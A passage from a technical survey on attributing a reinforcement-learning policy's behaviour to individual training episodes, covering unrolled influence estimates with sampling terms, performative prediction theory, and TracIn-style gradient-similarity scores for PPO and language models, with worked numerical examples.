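$$A_j=I-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_x\nabla^2\ell(\theta_t^{(j-1)},x),\qquad B_j=-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_x\nabla\ell(\theta_t^{(j-1)},x)\,\nabla\log P_t(x\mid\theta_t^{(0)})^\top.$$

$A$ captures the optimization effect and $B$ the sampling effect. $B$ multiplies the shift at the start of the round because the policy at that point collected the round's data. $B$ is zero in the removed record's own round because the buffer had already been collected when the record was removed. The RL-IF estimate is the inner product of the final shift with $\nabla f$. The optimization-only version, RL-IF-opt, sets $B$ to zero in every round.

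In the two-round example, deleting round 1 shifts the parameter by −0.5, and the original policy takes action 1 in round 2 with probability $p=\sigma(0.5)=0.622$. If it takes action 1, the optimization factor is $1-p(1-p)$, and the sampling factor, which is the gradient step times the score, is $(1-p)^2$. If it takes action 0, there is no reward and no update, so the shift stays the same.

| Action in round 2 | Optimization factor | Sampling factor | Estimated change in final θ |
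|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (probability 0.622) | 0.765 | 0.143 | −0.454 |
| 0 (probability 0.378) | 1 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Average | 0.854 | 0.089 | −0.471 |

On average, the optimization effect alone gives $-0.5\times0.854=-0.427$, and adding the sampling effect gives −0.471. The true expected change is −0.485. The sampling term is about a tenth as large as the optimization term, but including it removes three quarters of the error.

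A real run includes only one of the two actions, so one log gives only a noisy estimate of the expected effect, −0.471. This estimate does not approximate the −0.878 that coupled seeds give for this particular run.

The exact probability of a record includes the chance of reaching its state, which depends on every earlier action in the episode, but Liu and colleagues simplify the sampling term by using only the policy's probability for the action itself. For a language model, this omits much of the effect, because a shift in how an answer opens changes everything after the opening, while this version of $B$ counts only each token's probability given the text before it. GRPO would add another omission, because making one response less likely also changes the advantages of the other responses in its group, and $B$ pairs each record's gradient only with that record's own score.

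### Scoring every record in one backward pass

Carrying a separate shift forward for every record would be hopeless, because each shift is as large as the model. Hara and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the target, and Liu and colleagues do the same. The pass starts with $U=\nabla f(\theta_T)$. At each minibatch, from last to first, it does the following:

1. It scores every record in the minibatch as $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,U^\top\nabla\ell(\theta_t^{(j-1)},x)$.
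2. It adds $B^\top U$ to a running total for the round.
3. It replaces $U$ with $A^\top U$.

At the start of each round, it adds the running total to $U$ and continues into the previous round. One sweep computes every record's score for that target.

In the sampling step, $B^\top U$ is minus the sum, over the later records, of each record's influence score times the gradient of its log-probability. So if removing an early episode would make a later record 10% less likely, the effect of removing the episode includes 10% of the effect of removing that record. In the two-round example, removing round 1 makes a success in round 2 about 19% less likely to first order, and removing that success changes $\theta$ by −0.378. The product is −0.071, and the success happens 62% of the time, so the average contribution is −0.044, which is the gap between −0.427 and −0.471.

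Liu and colleagues use Hu and colleagues' proxy for return as the target, but they take the final policy as the reference and evaluate the proxy on episodes sampled from that policy. With exact advantages, the gradient of this proxy equals the policy gradient up to sign and scale. The scores then estimate, to first order, how much the final expected return would change.

An effect can change sign when followed over several rounds. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Liu and colleagues found that some records of the craft steadying itself looked harmful over a short horizon but beneficial over a longer one. Records from late in an episode also tended to score too high over the short horizon.

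The sweep computes $HU$ without building the Hessian, by differentiating the inner product of the gradient with the fixed vector $U$. This takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient. On the six control tasks of Liu and colleagues, computing the optimization-only scores took between 54% and 96% as long as training.

Storage may be the bigger obstacle for large models, because the sweep needs the parameters at every gradient step as well as the data. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, 200 rounds of four steps would take about 11 terabytes. An engineer could save only the parameters at the start of each round and recompute the steps in between, but this takes more computation. Liu and colleagues trained their 2.7-billion-parameter language model through small adapter matrices, which also keeps the saved copies small.

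Every new target function needs a new sweep. Wang and colleagues avoid this for fixed data by storing a compressed vector for each training example, so that scoring the example against any later target takes one dot product. Their method needs little computation because it replaces the Hessian with a sum of outer products of the examples' gradients, the generalized Gauss–Newton approximation. For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of a large text corpus, the vectors took up 171 GB.

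Liu and colleagues use the same approximation for their language model. It suits the cross-entropy loss of ordinary language modeling better than it suits a policy gradient, because an outer product of a gradient with itself never has negative curvature. The approximation therefore leaves out the stretching that records with negative advantages can cause.

### Earlier work on learning from self-generated data

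The split between updating and sampling appeared in meta-reinforcement learning before data attribution for reinforcement learning existed. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a starting policy to adapt to a new task after a few updates. The starting policy collects some episodes $\bar\tau$, an update $U$ produces an adapted policy, and the objective is the return on the adapted policy's episodes $\tau$. MAML, a well-known method, differentiates through the update but leaves out the starting policy's effect on which episodes $\bar\tau$ are collected.

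Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the objective with both roles visible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\theta'}}\big[R(\tau)\big]\Big],\qquad\theta'=U(\theta,\bar\tau).$$

The product rule then gives two terms. One follows $\theta$ through the update, as $A$ does. The other multiplies the later reward $R(\tau)$ by the score of the earlier episodes, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)$, which makes the policy more likely to collect data that lead to good updates. Stadie and colleagues called the method with both terms E-MAML. E-MAML learned faster than MAML on a gridworld whose rules changed from task to task, although MAML eventually reached a comparable score. *ProMP* (Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues, 2018) also addresses how to credit the data collected before an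 update.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA, 2017) applies the idea to two learners. Agent 1 maximizes $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$, its expected return after agent 2 has taken one learning step, and differentiates that step with respect to $\theta^1$. The step depends on $\theta^1$ because agent 1's behavior is part of the experience agent 2 learns from. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that LOLA also has a policy-gradient form for cases where agents have only sampled episodes.

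*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes the opponent takes plain gradient steps, so its calculation is inconsistent with any opponent that learns in another way. An attribution method that assumes the wrong optimizer has the same problem.

DiCE, the Infinitely Differentiable Monte-Carlo Estimator, automates the sampling terms. It multiplies each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but whose derivative is the score, so ordinary differentiation software produces the right terms at every order. However, *MAME* (2019) reports that DiCE's gradients have high variance when they assign credit to pre-update episodes.

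Like a DiCE factor, PPO's probability ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, and its derivative there is the score. If the loss keeps the recorded denominator, its Hessian already contains the product of gradient and score that $B$ would add. In the two-round example, switching from the log-probability loss to the ratio raises the average optimization factor from 0.854 to 0.942, the same value that the two effects gave together. Adding $B$ to the ratio loss counts the choice of action twice and gives −0.516, which is further from the true −0.485 than the −0.471 obtained without it.

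The double counting arises because $B$ treats the loss as a fixed function of each record. In a rerun, the altered policy would also change the denominator of the probability ratio. For actions at a given state, with advantages fixed and no clipping, the derivative of that denominator cancels $B$ exactly. Similarly, the KL penalty in the recursion keeps the policy near the original starting policy, whereas in a rerun it would keep the policy near the altered one.

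On two robot tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the optimization-only and full versions agreed almost equally well with retraining, and they took this as evidence that the sampling effect is small. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because for a ratio loss the optimization-only version may already include part of the sampling effect. On FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation task, the full version agreed better with retraining, though the measurements were noisy.

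### How far the theorem goes

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to drop the sampling term. Let $A_t$ be the product of a round's optimization factors and $C_t$ the same operator with the sampling terms included. Over the $N$ rounds after round $k$, their theorem states that

$$\Big\|\prod_tC_t-\prod_tA_t\Big\|\le\big(e^{\alpha}N^{\alpha}-1\big)\prod_t\|A_t\|,\qquad\alpha=\frac{G\sqrt{L_{\max}}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}.$$

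$G$ bounds the size of the loss gradients, $\Lambda$ the curvature, and $L_{\max}$ the mean squared size of the score. The learning rate must fall as $\eta_t=\eta_0/(M(t-k))$, with $\eta_0\Lambda<1$.

The proof first shows that the sampling terms change a single round's operator by at most a fraction $\alpha/(t-k)$ of its norm. The bound follows from compounding these fractions over the rounds and using the fact that $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$ is at most $1+\log N$. When $\alpha(1+\log N)$ is small, the bound is approximately equal to it and so grows only logarithmically with $N$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the bound allows a gap of 30% of the optimization term after 5 rounds and 75% after 100. With $\alpha=1$, it allows a gap of more than twelve times the optimization term after only 5 rounds, so it doesn't show that the gap is small.

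The bound relies mainly on the decaying learning rate. Liu and colleagues list a single learning rate for each control task. At a constant rate, the per-round fraction $c$ does not shrink, and the same argument gives a bound of $(1+c)^N-1$ after $N$ rounds. For $c=0.1$, the bound is 0.61 after 5 rounds and about 116 after 50.

Their measurements on Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, are also hard to reconcile with the smoothness condition, which requires $\eta_0\Lambda$ to be below 1. They measured a top curvature of about 2,400 and used a learning rate of 0.0001 with 20 passes over each buffer. Even with one gradient step per pass, $\eta_0$ would be 0.002 and $\eta_0\Lambda$ would be 4.8. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the Ant runs anyway, because they used Adam, which is not the optimizer the theorem assumes.

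The theorem is also limited because it compares operators by their largest possible effect. If later updates nearly erase one episode's shift, that episode's sampling effect could exceed its optimization effect without violating the bound. The theorem therefore cannot rule out a large sampling effect for the episode a developer cares about.

Liu and colleagues explain why the sampling term helped on FrozenLake but not on Ant by comparing the ratio $\eta\sqrt{L_{\max}}/\Lambda$, which is about 0.009 on FrozenLake and 0.0000005 on Ant. Most of that difference comes from dividing by the curvature $\Lambda$, which is 1.3 on FrozenLake. Without the division, the values for the two tasks differ by a factor of about ten. Dividing by the curvature has no basis in the theorem, where higher curvature makes the bound looser. Liu and colleagues leave open the question of when sampling effects become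 dominant.

Another of their theorems shows that the error from the linear approximation shrinks with the square of the minibatch size and the square of the number of steps per round. But the theorem does not account for minibatch noise, and it holds only when learning rates are so small that no shift can grow by more than a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, by the end of training. That limit excludes the unstable runs in which a single episode might matter most.

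### Clipping and Adam

The corners in PPO's clipped loss cause problems for these derivatives. Suppose a record has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.21, just over the limit of 1.2, so it contributes no gradient. If removing an earlier episode lowered the ratio to 1.19, the record would contribute its full gradient. The derivative along the original run misses that jump, much as a derivative with coupled seeds misses an action that flips. Liu and colleagues avoided ratio clipping in their data-selection and language-model experiments, so their results may not carry over to the clipped objectives that PPO and GRPO normally use.

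The optimizer is probably a larger source of error. The recursion assumes SGD, but Liu and colleagues used Adam for three of the six control tasks and for the language model. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and sets the step by dividing the first by the square root of the second. Removing an episode changes both averages, which also affects later steps. In the extreme case of Adam's first step, each parameter moves by the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. If the first batch contains only one record, halving that record's weight therefore leaves the step unchanged, while the SGD formula predicts that the step will halve.

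Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters in supervised learning. They separate errors caused by a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, errors caused by approximation, and numerical noise such as rounding. The optimizer was the main mismatch. They derived a version for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, that follows the shift in both running averages as well as in the parameters, at about three times the computation and working memory. They then compared both versions with retraining that left out one example at one step:

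| Model | Learning rate | Rank correlation, SGD formula | Rank correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every setting tested, but the first row shows how much error can remain. Nearly all of it came from the linear approximation. That error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removed example and the end of training. Over very short stretches of training, the corrected scores ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly, even at the highest of the three learning rates tested.

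Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples have unreliable estimates. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error. A similar warning attached to each episode's score would be useful in reinforcement learning, because checking a score there takes so much compute.

They did not test reinforcement learning, where following the recorded batches matches the altered run only if the question is about fixed-log replay. The digit networks also had much shorter training runs, of fewer than 100 steps, whereas 500 rounds on Ant with 20 passes each take at least 10,000. When Deng and colleagues used their scores to select training data for a digit network, the best look-ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. Unrolled estimates therefore look much more trustworthy over a few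 rounds than over a whole run, and Liu and colleagues limit their data filter, RINSE, to windows of at most five rounds on the control tasks.

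## Performative prediction: the theory of models that shape their own data

Unrolled estimates are most trustworthy over a few rounds, so they leave an episode's long-run effect uncertain. Research on performative prediction addresses the long run for models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework with the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and later retrains its model on the result. On-policy training has the same loop, with the policy in place of the bank's model and the next rollout buffer in place of the next set of loans.

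### Stable and optimal models

The framework rests on a distribution map, $\mathcal D(\theta)$, which is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Write

$$R(\varphi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\varphi)]$$

for the average loss of model $\varphi$ on the data that model $\theta$ produces. The performative risk of $\theta$ is $R(\theta,\theta)$, its loss on its own data. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable models from optimal ones:

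$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_\varphi R(\varphi,\theta_{\text{stable}}),\qquad\theta_{\text{opt}}=\arg\min_\theta R(\theta,\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, but retraining it the same way may produce a different model.

"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a coin whose bias depends on a feature $X$, which equals 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability $\frac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\frac12+(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)X$, so the coin leans towards the prediction. With squared loss, the stable model has $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, these are 0.143 and 0.25. The optimal model is more extreme because its predictions make the coin less random and therefore easier to predict.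 Retraining doesn't account for this effect because it treats the coin's bias as fixed.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal points lie close together when the data change little in response to the model and the loss is strongly convex. Without such conditions, the points can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

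### When retraining converges

Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced, so $\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\varphi R(\varphi,\theta_t)$. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique stable point if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, where

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data. Changing the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$, measured by how far data points must move on average to turn one distribution into the other.
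- $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss. Its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the parameters or in a data point.
- $\gamma$ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ in every direction.

To see why, suppose two models are a distance $d$ apart. Their data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so at any given parameters their average loss gradients differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. When both models are retrained, the gradient on the first model's data is zero at its new minimum, so the gradient on the second model's data is at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ there. Because the loss curves upwards by at least $\gamma$, the second model's new minimum is at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ away. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is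 below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from every starting point.

For attribution, the two models can come from the original run and a run without one episode. The theorem then gives conditions under which the episode's effect dies out, at least when each round collects enough data for sampling noise to be negligible.

The condition covers the worst case, so retraining may converge on a particular problem even when the condition isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues used data on 18,357 people to simulate credit scoring, with each simulated person adjusting some features to get a better score. Retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivity and diverged at high sensitivity. Taking one gradient step per round also converged at low sensitivity, even though none of the tested settings met the theorem's stricter condition for gradient steps.

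### A one-time shift and a permanent one

Suppose the data have mean $\mu+0.5\theta$, and each round sets $\theta$ to the mean of the new data. With the loss $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$, both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ equal 1, and $\varepsilon=0.5$ meets the condition. Ignoring sampling noise, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\mu+0.5\,\theta_t,$$

and the stable point is $2\mu$. Now compare a one-time shift of 0.1 in $\theta$ with a permanent shift of 0.1 in $\mu$:

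| Rounds after $\theta$ first changes | Change in θ from the one-time shift | Change in θ from the permanent shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.1875 |
| Many | 0 | 0.2 |

The one-time shift halves every round. The permanent shift adds 0.1 each round to half of the previous total, so the total approaches $0.1+0.05+0.025+\dots=0.2$.

A single episode resembles the one-time shift, while a flaw in the reward function, or a prompt that training keeps revisiting, resembles the permanent one. If a developer removed one early episode from such a source and let the altered policy collect new data, they might find almost no effect on the final policy and wrongly conclude that the source was harmless. But fixing the source would have changed the policy by twice the source's direct contribution to a single round.

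Fixed-log replay would miss half of the permanent effect. Each round here fits $\theta$ from scratch, so earlier rounds affect later ones only through the data they lead to. If we subtracted the source's 0.1 from every round's recorded data and changed nothing else, the final $\theta$ would fall by 0.1 instead of 0.2.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the current parameters rather than refitting from scratch, so one-time shifts last longer. With a gradient step of size 0.1 per round, the update becomes $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+0.1\,(\mu+0.5\theta_t-\theta_t)$, and a one-time shift keeps 95% of its size each round. If the later data were held fixed, it would keep 90%. After 30 rounds, 21% of the shift remains with feedback and only 4% without it, so a sampling effect that looks negligible in a two-round test could matter a good deal over a full run.

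Feedback can also counteract a shift. Perdomo and colleagues mention crime forecasts that send police to an area and so deter the predicted crime, which would make $\varepsilon$ negative. At $\varepsilon=-0.5$, with refitting from scratch, the one-time shift changes sign every round as it fades, and the permanent shift settles at only 0.067.

### The performative gradient

Retraining stops at a stable point because it ignores how a change in $\theta$ would change the data. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, follow the full gradient of the performative risk instead. If $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability of data point $z$ under $\mathcal D(\theta)$, this gradient is

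$$\nabla_\theta R(\theta,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient with the data held fixed. The second comes from the score-function identity and measures how the loss changes because the data change. At the coin's stable point the first term is zero and the second is −0.086, so a larger $\theta$ would lower the risk.

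A bank doesn't know how borrowers will respond to a new model, so the method of Izzo and colleagues estimates the second term by comparing data from successive deployments. Reinforcement learning in a fixed environment avoids this difficulty because the second term requires differentiating only the policy's own probabilities. If the loss is minus the episode's reward, the first term is zero and the second is the policy gradient with its sign reversed.

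A policy-gradient update accounts for how changing the policy changes the episodes it generates. It does not account for how those episodes will affect later updates, and an attribution method has to trace those effects.

The same missing derivative appears in the influence function. Suppose a source of data gets a small permanent extra weight, which adds $g$ to the average loss gradient at a stable point. The classical condition for the resulting parameter shift, $H\Delta+g=0$, assumes fixed data. If the data respond to the model, it becomes

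$$(H+C)\,\Delta+g=0,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)^\top\big].$$

$C$ contains the same product of gradient and score as the sampling term in Liu and colleagues' RL-IF. In the mean-fitting example, $H=1$ and $C=-0.5$. Including $C$ gives the correct change of 0.2 for the permanent shift, whereas leaving it out gives 0.1.

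### Environments that react to the policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the framework to settings where the policy changes the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. A recommender system, for instance, can change what its users like.

They show the gap between stable and optimal policies with an example that has one state and two actions. Suppose the policy takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward for $a$ is $0.5-0.2\theta$, and the reward for action $b$ is $0.5+0.2\theta$. Whenever $\theta$ is above zero, $b$ has the higher reward, so ordinary training lowers $\theta$ until the policy always takes $b$. That policy is stable and has an average reward of 0.5. A policy that takes $a$ a quarter of the time averages 0.525, because taking $a$ sometimes raises the reward for $b$.

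For an on-policy learner in a fixed environment, a stable policy is also an optimal one. The policy still affects what data enters the next buffer, but it doesn't change the reward for an action in a given state or the probabilities of the next state. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) describes conventional reinforcement learning as the special case with fixed dynamics.

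RLVR with a fixed set of prompts and a fixed answer checker belongs to this special case. Removing an episode can change which responses the model later samples, but not how the checker grades a given response. If developers retrain a reward model on the policy's outputs during the run, or if the policy plays against an opponent that is also learning, removing an episode could also change the reward that the same response would later receive. An attribution method would then need to account for this third effect, in addition to the optimization and sampling effects.

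Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if a strong enough penalty discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of 0.01, their bound requires a penalty weight of about 76,000, which would far outweigh any rewards between 0 and 1.

More recent work aims for the optimal policy instead. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive a policy gradient for environments that react. Leaving out discounting, they estimate it by averaging

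$$\sum_t\Big[\hat A_t\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big)+\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

over episodes, where $P_\theta$ and $r_\theta$ are the transition probabilities and rewards under the current policy, and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. In a fixed environment the derivatives of $P_\theta$ and $r_\theta$ vanish, which leaves the ordinary policy gradient.

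On a small gridworld, their method reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while a retraining method that settled almost immediately stayed near zero. Their theoretical guarantee is less impressive because, for the family of environments they analyze in most detail, it allows a remaining shortfall as large as the highest return any policy could earn.

The formula also requires the derivative of the environment's response, which a developer would rarely have. Chen and Huang avoid this requirement by trying slightly different policies and comparing their returns. They prove that this method converges to the optimal policy when regularization is strong compared with the environment's response. Trying these policies takes extra interaction, much as resampled retraining does.

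### Where the theory stops

The convergence theorem requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction. Neural network losses don't curve this way, and negative advantages add more downward curvature. No positive $\gamma$ therefore exists, so no sensitivity, however small, meets the condition. Li and Wai (2024) point out in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* that even the retraining rule becomes ambiguous, because the loss on a given dataset can have several minima.

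A weaker proven result is that stochastic gradient descent approaches a point where the average gradient on the model's own data is close to zero. The remaining error grows with the data's sensitivity to the model and with the noise in the gradients. Taking several gradient steps between data collections, as PPO does, reduces the error. But the result does not imply that two runs end at the same point, so it cannot show that an episode's effect fades.

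When retraining has several stable points, a one-time shift can even grow. Suppose the data in the mean-fitting example have mean $\tanh(2\theta)$. Retraining then has stable points at about −0.957, 0 and 0.957, but any small disturbance drives it away from 0. A run at $\theta=-0.05$ would end at −0.957. A single shift of 0.1 moves it to 0.05, and it ends at 0.957 instead, so the initial difference of 0.1 grows to 1.91. The loss is as well behaved as before, but the sensitivity near zero is 2, twice what the theorem allows. If on-policy training has similar tipping points, an episode close to one could permanently change the policy, while the same episode at another time would have almost no lasting effect.

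*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just above the theorem's threshold, computing an approximately stable point is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model.

If the data change abruptly in response to the model, there may be no stable point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by choosing at random among all the models that a run produced. They prove that this mixture approaches stability, however the data respond, if the run's average loss approaches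 that of the best single model in hindsight. But a developer usually deploys one checkpoint, and the theorem does not apply to the final checkpoint alone.

Mixtures give a weaker guarantee for policies in a reactive environment. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that a mixture can always reach local stability, a criterion that weights possible improvements by how often the current policies visit each state. The paper also constructs an environment where every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount, because some other policy would do better by reaching different states.

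Finally, a training run may stop long before it nears a stable point. Anagnostides and colleagues note that the number of retraining rounds needed grows roughly as $1/(1-\rho)$ when $\rho=\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is close to 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.99 in the mean-fitting example, a permanent shift of 0.1 in $\mu$ from a recurring source would eventually change $\theta$ by 10. After 50 rounds, the change would be only 3.95, while the effect of a one-time shift from a single episode would still be 61% of its original size. An influence estimate based on the stable point would therefore overstate the recurring source's effect by a factor of 2.5 and wrongly put the single episode's effect at zero.

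## Scoring rollouts by gradient similarity

A developer can't use the theory of performative prediction to determine whether a particular episode's effect will fade or grow. Another family of scores takes less compute and ignores the long run. Each score compares two directions in parameter space at the time of an update: the one in which a piece of data pushed the policy, and the one that would strengthen the behavior of interest. If the two roughly agree, the data count as having helped strengthen the behavior.

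### One update at a time

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced the basic method, TracIn, for supervised learning. Suppose SGD takes one step on a training example $z$, so that $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$. If the step is small, the loss on a test example $z'$ falls by about

$$\ell(\theta_t,z')-\ell(\theta_{t+1},z')\approx\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z')\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_{t+1})=\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z')\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z).$$

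A minibatch step averages the gradients of $b$ examples, so each example gets credit for its own dot product divided by $b$. TracIn adds up these credits over every step that used the example:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z\in D_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z')\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z).$$

On a small digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes in test loss after single updates had a correlation of 0.978. That supports the approximation for a whole minibatch over one step. It doesn't test how TracIn divides credit among the examples in the minibatch, or what would have happened without a given example.

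Garima and colleagues tested TracIn mainly by using it to find wrong labels. They changed 10% of the labels in a set of small photographs and ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and another method. But an example's influence on its own loss is the squared length of its gradient times the learning rate, summed over steps. The result therefore shows that wrong labels produce large gradients, and is weaker evidence that TracIn can trace the effect of one example on another.

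TracIn omits how later updates change an example's effect. It evaluates the target's gradient at the step where the example was used, whereas the unrolled formula carries the example's shift through each later step. In the two-round example, with the final $\theta$ as the target, TracIn gives round 1 a score of 0.5 and round 2 a score of 0.378. Under fixed-log replay, round 1's 0.5 would shrink to 0.378.

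TracIn divides up the change that training produced, so its credits sum to 0.878, exactly how far $\theta$ moved. A leave-one-out effect instead compares two runs, and the two fixed-log effects sum to only 0.755. Garima and colleagues see TracIn's additivity as an advantage when a dataset contains near-copies, because deleting one copy may change almost nothing even though the copies matter together.

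### A local score for PPO

Hu and colleagues adapt TracIn to PPO by restricting it to a single round. The policy affects which data enter the next buffer, but the buffer is fixed during a round, so the TracIn derivation applies. They score the records in round $k$'s buffer by their contribution to the change from $\theta_k$ to $\theta_{k+1}$. In their conference slides, they ask "which experience is most helpful or harmful" for the agent's current stage of training.

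They score records rather than episodes because PPO trains on records. If $\theta_k^{(j-1)}$ is the policy just before step $j$ of the round, record $z$ scores

$$I(z)=\sum_{j:\,z\in D_k^{(j)}}\nabla f(\theta_k^{(j-1)})\cdot\nabla L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta_k^{(j-1)},z).$$

PPO maximizes $L^{\text{CLIP}}$, so a positive score means that the record pushed the target function $f$ up. The formula omits the learning rate and batch size, which don't affect the ranking when they are constant within a round. In the control tasks, each buffer held 2,048 records, and PPO made ten passes over it in minibatches of 64, for 320 updates per round. Each record's score is therefore a sum of ten dot products, one per pass. The dot product is zero on any pass where clipping makes the objective constant for that record.

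Hu and colleagues use two target functions. The first is for explaining a particular action $a$ in a particular state $s$:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The second is for explaining performance. Expected return itself would be awkward, because the episodes that define it change with the policy and their raw returns are noisy. Hu and colleagues replace it with

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big],$$

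where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy and $\hat A_{\text{ref}}$ its estimated advantages. This target rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. Their reference is the policy at the start of the round. That policy collected the buffer, so the same records can serve as both training data and test data, and the method needs no extra episodes.

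For language models, each score covers a prompt and its whole response. The return target is then the log-probability of the response multiplied by the advantage at its last token, where the reward model assigns the reward.

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, also score whole responses, but their target is the cross-entropy loss on a validation set of worked answers that people prefer. They compute the dot product only once per response, at the current policy. Their target doesn't depend on the policy's own advantage estimates, but a correct answer with unusual reasoning could score badly.

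### Two records, two scores

The one-parameter policy shows where a score's sign comes from. At $\theta=0.5$, the policy takes action 1 with probability 0.622. If the target is the log-probability of action 1, its gradient is $1-0.622=0.378$. PPO's ratio is 1 at the start of a round, so a record's gradient is its advantage times the gradient of its own action's log-probability.

| Record | Gradient of its objective | Influence score |
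|---|---|---|
| Action 1, advantage +1 | 0.378 | 0.378 × 0.378 = 0.14 |
| Action 0, mistaken advantage +1 | −0.622 | 0.378 × (−0.622) = −0.24 |
| Action 0, advantage −1 | 0.622 | 0.378 × 0.622 = 0.24 |

Action 0 earns no reward, so its advantage should be negative. Training on this failure would then help the policy, but the mistaken positive advantage makes it harmful. The harm is larger than the benefit from the success, because the policy takes action 0 less often and the log-probability of a rarer action has a larger gradient here.

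With a step size of 1, training on the first record would raise the target by 0.13, and training on the second would lower it by 0.28. The first-order scores are therefore 13% too high and 17% too small for a step this large. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for the first record is only about 1% too high.

### When the return target tracks the return

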